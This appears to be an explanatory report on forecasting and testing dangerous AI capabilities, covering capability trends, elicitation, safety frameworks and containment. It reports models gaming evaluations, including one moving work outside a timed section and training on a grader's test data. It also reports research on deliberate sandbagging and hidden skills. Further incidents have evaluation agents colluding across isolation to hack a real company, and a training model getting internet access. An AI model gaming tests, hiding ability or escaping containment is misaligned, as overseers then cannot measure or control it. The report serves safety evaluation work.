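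AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its internal estimate for the period since late 2024 was every 4.7 months. Over a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

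AISI had checked whether the February estimate depended on any one model by leaving out each model in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate was also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's data on general software tasks. It therefore described past progress fairly robustly, but the next two models still exceeded the trend it implied.

Nobody can say exactly how far above the trend Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The limit keeps results for old and new models comparable, but it understates what the new ones can do. Without it, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

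This is a serious weakness for early warning, because models that improve faster than expected also reach the end of the test sooner, making the measurement least precise when precision would be most useful. AISI could tell that progress had exceeded its trend but not whether two exceptional models had appeared or a faster trend had begun.

### Telling a faster trend from a single jump

In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to answer a similar question about its own models using the AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch's.

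Anthropic kept only the models that had set a new company record. It chose a date when the trend might have changed, fitted one straight line to the models before it and another to those after, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 would mean that progress had not sped up. Anthropic did this for three dates, one for each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

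The range is wide because the later line covers very few models. If the trend changed at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. If it changed at Opus 4.6, the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4, but the second line then depends on only two models, announced two months apart. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later with the same score, that slope would have been about half as steep and the ratio close to 2.

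The score is uncertain too, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview. Under the index's formula with a slope of 1, a model four units above a benchmark's difficulty would score 98.2% and a model five units above it would score 99.3%, so a few faulty questions could hide the gap between them. To measure the uncertainty, Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and the range for Mythos Preview was large. Anthropic also recalculated the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend at first.

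Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was back near the old trend. In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic put that trend at 13.6 points a year, with Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it and Opus 4.7 just 1.0 point above. At that rate, Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend and Opus 4.7 less than one month ahead. Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so it couldn't show how fast Anthropic's best models were improving, although its position near the trend made Mythos Preview look like a single jump.

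Later evidence favors a faster trend. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after an 11-week investigation with access to internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes it as finding that scores on Anthropic's index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or roughly two years of progress in one.

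Outsiders could not have worked this out from public models. METR's data included unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that there was one jump at Mythos Preview and that the rate was otherwise unchanged. The estimate before the latest internal models was about 1.7.

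METR thinks most of the current acceleration probably comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. In April, Anthropic had attributed the jump to human research. It said it had interviewed the people responsible, and that they had made the advances without much help from the AI models of the time. Its staff reported being about four times as productive with Mythos Preview, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of overall progress, partly because experiments also need computing power. Both accounts can be right, since METR says other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If METR is right about the present, progress could speed up further as the models improve, and dangerous skills would then appear earlier than a straight line through past scores predicts.

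Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so others can't properly check these conclusions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted this in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but said revealing what drives the speedup could help other developers go faster. He also wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

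The change may be smaller on other measures. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, the best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only about 17% faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, though the two figures cover different periods.

The acceleration may also be limited to some fields. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, but they mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers have trained models heavily. It found no acceleration on another test, WeirdML V2, but might have missed one because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. These results justify more concern about hacking than about laboratory biology.

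### How well experts have predicted

An expert may know about things that a trend line doesn't reflect, such as a planned training run or a promising new method. The best-known test of such judgment in AI began in 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores. The forecasters expected the best model to score about 13% on competition mathematics by June 2022, but a Google model scored 50%. CSET noted that the forecasters' predictions for 2023 were much more accurate.

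In a study published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists and 22 experienced forecasters about biological weapons. One question was when a language model would match a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the specialists expected this to happen after 2030, but testing then showed that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had probably done it already.

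This mistake is more worrying for the question of danger than the one about mathematics. The typical specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained abilities such as this one. A government that had planned around the specialists' dates would have expected at least five more years. But predicting a test score is different from judging what the score means. The laboratory trial with mid-2025 models, for example, found no sign that the models helped people finish the core tasks. The specialists may have predicted the test result too late and also overestimated the danger that follows from it.

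Forecasters have also overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, would reach 85% by the end of August. In a discussion under tdo's post, Aaron Staley pointed out that the best score was only 75% after GPT-5's release. Another commenter noted that the scenario's curve for the 80% time horizon reached 4 hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of only 5.3 hours, and 80% horizons are usually several times shorter.

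These are the predictions with a clear enough outcome to compare, together with one by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Mowshowitz mentions.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on competition mathematics, June 2022 | About 13% | 50% |
| When a model matches expert virologists on a written test | After 2030 | Probably by April 2025 |
| Best SWE-bench score, end of August 2025 | 85% | About 75% shortly before |
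| 80% time horizon, end of 2025 | 4 hours | 25 minutes in August, and probably still far below 4 hours in November |
| How much AI would speed up progress in 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times | About 2 times at Anthropic, by METR's uncertain estimate |

The outcome in the last row includes causes other than AI, so Greenblatt's error may be smaller than it looks. Mowshowitz thinks METR's result should not have surprised anyone, and says it puts Anthropic several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. If he is right, that scenario underestimated the pace of AI research in 2026, although it had overestimated benchmark scores for 2025.

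Five examples can't establish how often experts are wrong, or in which direction. People tend to discuss forecasts that failed badly more than accurate ones. But the examples do show that experts can be wrong by several years about a skill that matters for biological weapons. A developer that waits until the median forecast date to start testing is taking a large risk, even if forecasters are as likely to be early as late.

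### Sudden jumps in other technologies

The history of other technologies gives some idea of how common large jumps are. In 2020, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published a survey of 37 technological trends, including the size of ships and the power of explosives. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. Ten events clearly produced a jump of more than a century on at least one trend. One was the development of the first nuclear weapons, which counted because they were much more powerful for their weight than earlier explosives.

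About a third of the trends had at least one jump this large. Across the whole record, such jumps occurred about once per trend every thousand years. This rate is probably too high, because the researchers had looked for trends in which they suspected a jump. Old records are also sparse, so steady progress that nobody recorded can look like a sudden advance. And technologies that improve over centuries may be a poor guide to AI, where the best models change every few months.

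The survey suggests that a forecaster should usually expect a trend to continue, while allowing a small chance of something far outside it. But it included only jumps worth at least ten years of progress. Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's general trend and seven months ahead of Epoch AI's trend in hacking, so it wasn't a jump by that standard. A seven-month lead can still matter a lot to people who must repair software before attackers get a similar model.

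## Testing for dangerous capabilities before a model is released

A developer can use a forecast to estimate when a dangerous skill will appear, but the estimate may be wrong by months or years. The developer still has to test each new model and decide what to do with it.

Shevlane and colleagues argued for this kind of testing in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). They distinguished what a model can do from what it tends to do, because a well-behaved model may still be dangerous if someone gets around its training. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests only what the model can do. Their paper lists nine abilities to look for, including cyberattacks, manipulating people and acquiring weapons. In *FUSE* (2026), Jin, Zhang and colleagues credit Phuong and colleagues with putting the proposal into practice.

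Phuong and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 1.0 models in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They found no strong dangerous capabilities, but they did find early signs of some. When a model couldn't finish a task, they recorded which intermediate goals it had reached. In some tests, an expert also picked the best of several actions the model proposed at each step, and the researchers measured how much of this help the model needed. Researchers can use these measurements to distinguish a model that narrowly fails from one that is far from succeeding.

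### From a threat to a decision

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview shows how a developer turns a general worry into a decision. Anthropic starts with a threat model, which describes who might do harm, how, and with what help. It has two for chemical and biological weapons. In the first, people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make a kind of weapon that already exists. In the second, an expert team with moderate resources makes a new kind that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic compares the help a model gives with what the tools available in 2023 could provide. With a more recent baseline, each model could look harmless because the one before it already helped nearly as much.

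Nobody can directly test whether a model could help someone make a weapon without actually helping someone make one, so evaluators use tasks that stand in for parts of the work. For known weapons, these include writing a laboratory plan for a virus and answering virology questions that include images. For new weapons, Anthropic asks biologists to devise a credible catastrophic scenario with the model's help, and has the model design biological sequences from a small amount of unpublished data.

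The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. Anthropic tests a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals. It gives the model search and other tools, studies failed attempts, and rewrites the prompts. For the automated tests, it runs several checkpoints and reports the highest score. Trials with people take longer, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier checkpoint that had done about as well on the automated tests.

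Graders then score the results and check them for cheating. In one of Anthropic's tests of AI research skills, Mythos Preview had to make a training program run faster, and it moved the work outside the timed section. In another, it found the grader's test data and trained a forecasting model on it. Anthropic excluded these attempts from the scores.

A developer may also use a language model as the grader. Jin and colleagues compared such a grader with three human experts in their tests of 12 commercial models. The grader ranked the answers in a fairly similar order, but on 100-point scales it gave scores 23.8 points higher than the experts did for resisting dangerous requests and 18.4 points higher for how usable the harmful content was. Jin and colleagues therefore use it only to rank models. Errors this large matter much more when a developer compares a score with a fixed pass mark.

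For Mythos Preview, Anthropic set such marks in advance for what it called notable capability.

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
| Virology questions with images | Average expert score, 0.221 | 0.574 |
| Laboratory plan for a known virus | Under 1.8 critical failures on average | 4.3 |
| Expert ratings, known weapons | Median of at least 2 out of 4 | 2 |
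| Expert ratings, new weapons | A 4 from a third of the experts, and at least three of them | No 4s |
| Catastrophic scenario | One plan that is credible and owes much to the model | None |
| Designing biological sequences | Better than three quarters of human participants | Reached |
| The same, higher mark | Better than the best participant | Not reached |

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. There is no formula for deciding from these eight results whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether the model had reached the threshold for known weapons, and applied strong safeguards regardless, including classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests. It concluded that the model fell short of the threshold for new weapons because it had poor strategic judgment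 and was weak at open-ended science.

Anthropic admitted that, read literally, the threshold in its policy already covered Mythos Preview and many other models, since they make expert teams more productive and so give them "significant help". It said it had meant greater help, comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and would probably revise the text. Anthropic (2026) records that it did so in May. The old wording probably did cover too much, but when a developer rewrites a threshold that its model arguably meets, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has clarified the threshold or weakened it.

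### Why a test gives only a lower bound

A model that fails a test may still have the skill, because the testers may have used the wrong prompt, tools or time limit, as with PaLM's Bengali. A score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do at that task, but not on the harm it could cause, because the real-world task may be much harder than the test.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques for improving a finished model, such as better prompts, tools, and choosing the best of several answers. They estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same gain as each technique. Most techniques matched the gain from using more than five times the training compute, and some from more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures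 describe models from 2023 and particular benchmarks, so they can't simply be multiplied together or applied to current models.

Changing the scaffold, the software that runs a model's tools and organizes its work, can also produce large gains in more recent models. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up a small program for AI chips. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup would take a skilled person 8 hours and a 300-fold speedup 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the standard scaffold, just below the 8-hour mark, and 427-fold with an experimental one, well above the 40-hour mark. With the experimental scaffold, it also beat the newer Mythos Preview, which reached 399-fold with the standard one.

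A scaffold can determine whether a model succeeds at all. Cheng and colleagues note that on ExploitBench, one model besides Mythos Preview gained complete control of Chrome's V8, through 2 of the 41 flaws, but only with a proprietary scaffold.

Models also perform better with more computing time, which attackers can buy without special expertise. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved models' results by up to 59%. The gains had not leveled off at 100 million tokens.

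Fine-tuning matters most when a developer publishes a model's parameters, because anyone can then train the model further. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned one to be as good as possible at dangerous biology tasks and hacking exercises. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged below its threshold for serious danger. Fine-tuning is a much stronger test than prompting the original model, though a determined attacker might find better training data or spend more.

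Testers also make ordinary mistakes. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens of text at a time, even those that could handle a million. It repeated its tests of Opus 4.6 and says the corrected scores didn't change its earlier decisions. In 2024, it admitted that some of its tests didn't use basic techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

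Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test.

### Finding a skill that someone has hidden

Researchers can check an elicitation method by hiding a skill in a model and testing whether the method recovers it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to show their full ability only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password and measured how much of the skill returned.

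A few good demonstrations were often enough to restore a password-locked skill completely. Fine-tuning on one skill could also unlock others, even ones with a different password. When the researchers had no demonstrations but could score the model's answers, reinforcement learning often worked too. Fine-tuning was less reliable without good demonstrations. This is a serious limitation when the model is better than any person at a skill, because nobody can demonstrate full performance.

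In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues made the skills harder to recover by using a different training method to hide them. Better prompts could still bring out the hidden knowledge on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered the ability to write code. A developer that relies on prompting could therefore underestimate what a model can do, even with a good estimate of what it knows.

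In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers from AISI and elsewhere split into two teams. One team trained some models to do badly on purpose, and the other tried to identify them. The second team couldn't identify them reliably, partly because a model that imitates a weak model well is hard to tell apart from one that is actually weak. Further training on a single correct demonstration restored the hidden performance, but it sometimes improved ordinary models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been trained to do badly.

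If a little fine-tuning gives a model a dangerous skill, whether it taught the skill or uncovered it matters less for a safety test, because anyone with access to the model's parameters can get the same result. The larger doubt is whether these experiments resemble real cases. The researchers hid the skills with fairly brief training, and a skill that a model failed to show for some other reason might be easier or harder to recover.

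### When to test

A test just before release comes too late for some risks, because the developer's own staff may have been using the model for weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, employee use and outside release, and requires a safety review before each new stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, since it can't yet be confident how the model will behave.

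Testing unfinished checkpoints gives the earliest warning, but later training may change the results. Testing the finished model gives more accurate results but leaves less time to act on them. A model can also become more dangerous after release, without a change to its parameters, when somebody builds a better scaffold or connects it to new tools. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. OpenAI has therefore built automated tests that it can run frequently, alongside slower studies by experts.

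Between two tests, a model can cross a danger level without anyone noticing. A developer can guard against this by setting an alarm lower:

safety margin = yearly progress × years between tests + later gains from elicitation + measurement error.

Suppose a capability index rises 15 points a year, close to the recent rate of Epoch AI's index, and the developer tests every six months. The index would then rise 7.5 points between tests. Suppose also that better elicitation might add 3 points after the test and that the measurement could be 2 points too low, though these two figures are only illustrative. The margin is then 7.5 + 3 + 2 = 12.5 points, so if the danger level were 170, the developer would set the alarm at 157.5.

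| Situation | Safety margin |
|---|---|
| Tests every six months | 12.5 points |
| Tests every three months | 8.75 points |
| Tests every six months, and progress 1.9 times as fast | 19.25 points |
| Tests every six months, and three more months to prepare safeguards | 16.25 points |
| Tests every six months, and a model 5.8 points above the trend | 18.3 points |

The increase of 1.9 times is METR's estimate of the recent change at Anthropic, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend on Anthropic's index. Either would have used up a margin of 12.5 points. The formula also assumes the safeguards are ready when the alarm goes off. If they take three months to build, the model may pass the danger level before they are finished.

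The drawback of a wide margin is that, with scores rising 15 points a year, the alarm would go off ten months before an average model reached the danger level. A harder problem is that nobody knows which score on a general index corresponds to danger. Mythos Preview was further ahead in hacking than in general ability, so a developer would do better to measure the dangerous skill itself and set the margin on that scale.

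Anthropic tried to use such a margin in its first policy, from 2023, which required tests every three months and a sixfold buffer in training scale. By 2024 it had finished one round of tests three days late and found it couldn't establish the buffer with confidence. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed elicitation. That aim is reasonable, but at 15 points a year, the longer interval also raises the progress between tests from 3.75 points to 7.5.

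Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, up to 2.2 in 2025, required a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better training methods, so a model trained twice as efficiently counts as having used twice as much compute. The six-month condition covered existing models that people had learned to use better. Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026.

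### What three developers commit to

Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety policy in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that most of these policies describe capability thresholds for developers to compare test results with. The commitments of the three leading developers differ in how much they leave to judgment.

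| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retesting | A system card for each major model and regular Risk Reports on all its models | Frequent automated tests, studies by experts and a review before each stage | Regular tests of its most powerful models |
| Early warning | Marks of notable capability on single tests | A High level below the Critical one | Tests that flag a model approaching a critical level |
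| At a threshold | An assessment of whether safeguards keep the overall risk low | At High, no release without sufficient safeguards; at Critical, safeguards during development too | Safeguards that start before the model reaches the level |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy still has thresholds, but it puts less emphasis than earlier versions on whether a model has crossed one and more on the total risk after safeguards. The news report *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports external review* says the company will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside experts reviewing it under certain conditions. If Anthropic releases a "significantly more capable" model between reports, it must explain how the new model changes the assessment. An April update clarifies that the company may pause development even when the policy doesn't require it. GovAI considers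 honesty about constraints better than commitments a company won't keep, but adds that the benefit depends on how Anthropic applies the new rules.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the most definite rules of the three. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI won't release it until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also do this during development, even if it never plans to release the model. A group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends whether the safeguards are sufficient, and top management decides. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the document because the company's models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023. A separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers OpenAI's legal duties, including those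 under the European Union's AI Act.

Google DeepMind (2024) was the clearest about early warning. It promised to test often enough to be warned before a model reached what it calls a Critical Capability Level. Its first policy also said that, if safeguards weren't ready in time, it would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as more precise tests. Version 2.0 added that the company would test any model that might be an exceptional advance on earlier ones, and would set an alert threshold for its warning tests. The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April, added Tracked Capability Levels in some fields, as Google DeepMind (2025) explains in an updated post.

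A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. The criticism is fair, since Google DeepMind promises in *Frontier safety* to involve external parties only "where required or appropriate". It also largely applies to the other two companies, because each chooses its own tests and decides what the results mean.

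### Two decisions in 2026

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners mainly because of its hacking ability, although no threshold in the company's policy required this. Under that policy, Anthropic assessed the model for known weapons, new weapons, misaligned behavior (acting against its developers' intentions) and automated research. The system card covered hacking in a separate chapter, and Anthropic states that the release decision didn't stem from the policy. The company found the skill and acted on it in time, but another developer with the same policy could have released the model without breaking its rules.

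In June, Anthropic chose a middle way between releasing a model and restricting it. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same parameters, but Fable 5 is public and has extra classifiers. When these detect a request about hacking or biology in Anthropic's apps, an older model answers instead (Opus 4.8 at the time of release). Anthropic says breaking the hacking safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible. Fable 5's safety therefore depends on the classifiers as well as the capability tests.

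OpenAI's threshold had more direct consequences. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model reaches the Critical level in hacking if it can, with little or no human guidance, find unknown flaws in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out this level of capability in GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development, so it paused work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules.

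OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives this result and a break-in by other OpenAI models as reasons to strengthen safeguards throughout training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and was still holding back its largest planned run. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, with limits on its hacking abilities.

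In this case, a threshold changed how OpenAI trained a model as well as how it released it. But the rule requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI reached its conclusion only after much of the development was done. To comply from the start, a developer needs a forecast or an early test that correctly predicts whether the model will gain the skill.

The two cases also show how much the companies' thresholds differ. Mythos Preview had exploited previously unknown flaws by April, so it arguably met OpenAI's definition of Critical five months before Astra got that rating. Mythos Preview's developer had no such threshold in its own policy.

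### Tests that were too easy, and skills nobody tested

Tests of AI research skill became too easy, as tests of hacking did. Anthropic had used a set of research tasks to rule out dangerous skill at AI research, reasoning that a model that failed them couldn't greatly speed up the company's work. Mythos Preview exceeded the company's thresholds for top human performance on nearly all of them, so the tasks could no longer rule out dangerous skill.

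Anthropic relied instead on staff experience, and concluded that the model couldn't replace its researchers. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace a junior researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance that it could with three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, but it didn't do so. It has said it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

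Anthropic's threshold for AI research is crossed when AI doubles the pace of progress. METR's October estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup at the company includes gains from other causes, so it doesn't show that a model had crossed the threshold. But the estimate was close enough that the decision depended on how much of the speedup came from AI, which can't be determined from benchmark scores.

A test also can't detect a skill or behavior that nobody thought to include. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on a problem for a long time. When OpenAI let a limited number of employees use the model, new kinds of failure appeared that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. Limited internal use can therefore serve as a test, if someone is watching closely and the model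 can't do much damage.

Jin and colleagues deliberately exclude three things from their framework: models acting on their own over long periods, several models working together, and actions in the physical world. The omissions are understandable because such tests are slow and expensive. But in 2026 models did the first two while their developers were testing them for something else.

### Keeping a test inside the laboratory

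To measure a capable model's hacking ability properly, testers give it tools, time and few restrictions. If the model hacks better than expected, the test itself can cause harm. In July, agents (models that take actions through tools) in one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations broke into the real systems of Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

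Isolation had failed in two ways, because the agents could reach both the internet and each other. Monitoring also failed, since OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had breached three real organizations since April, the Anadolu Agency reported in July. Misconfigured evaluations caused those breaches.

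OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access. It runs them inside several layers of isolation and has strong models try to break out, to find weaknesses first. Automated monitors look for signs of unauthorized access, and the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

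Even so, another model gained limited access to the internet on September 20, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The model, which was still in training, exploited a mistake in the settings of the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI halted the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

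A developer has to decide how strongly to contain a model before knowing how good it is at breaking out, which the test is partly meant to measure. The safest assumption is that it will be better at this than the previous model by more than the trend predicts. But stricter isolation may make the model's score too low, because a model without internet access lacks tools and information that a real attacker would have. The developer then has to leave a larger margin below the danger level.
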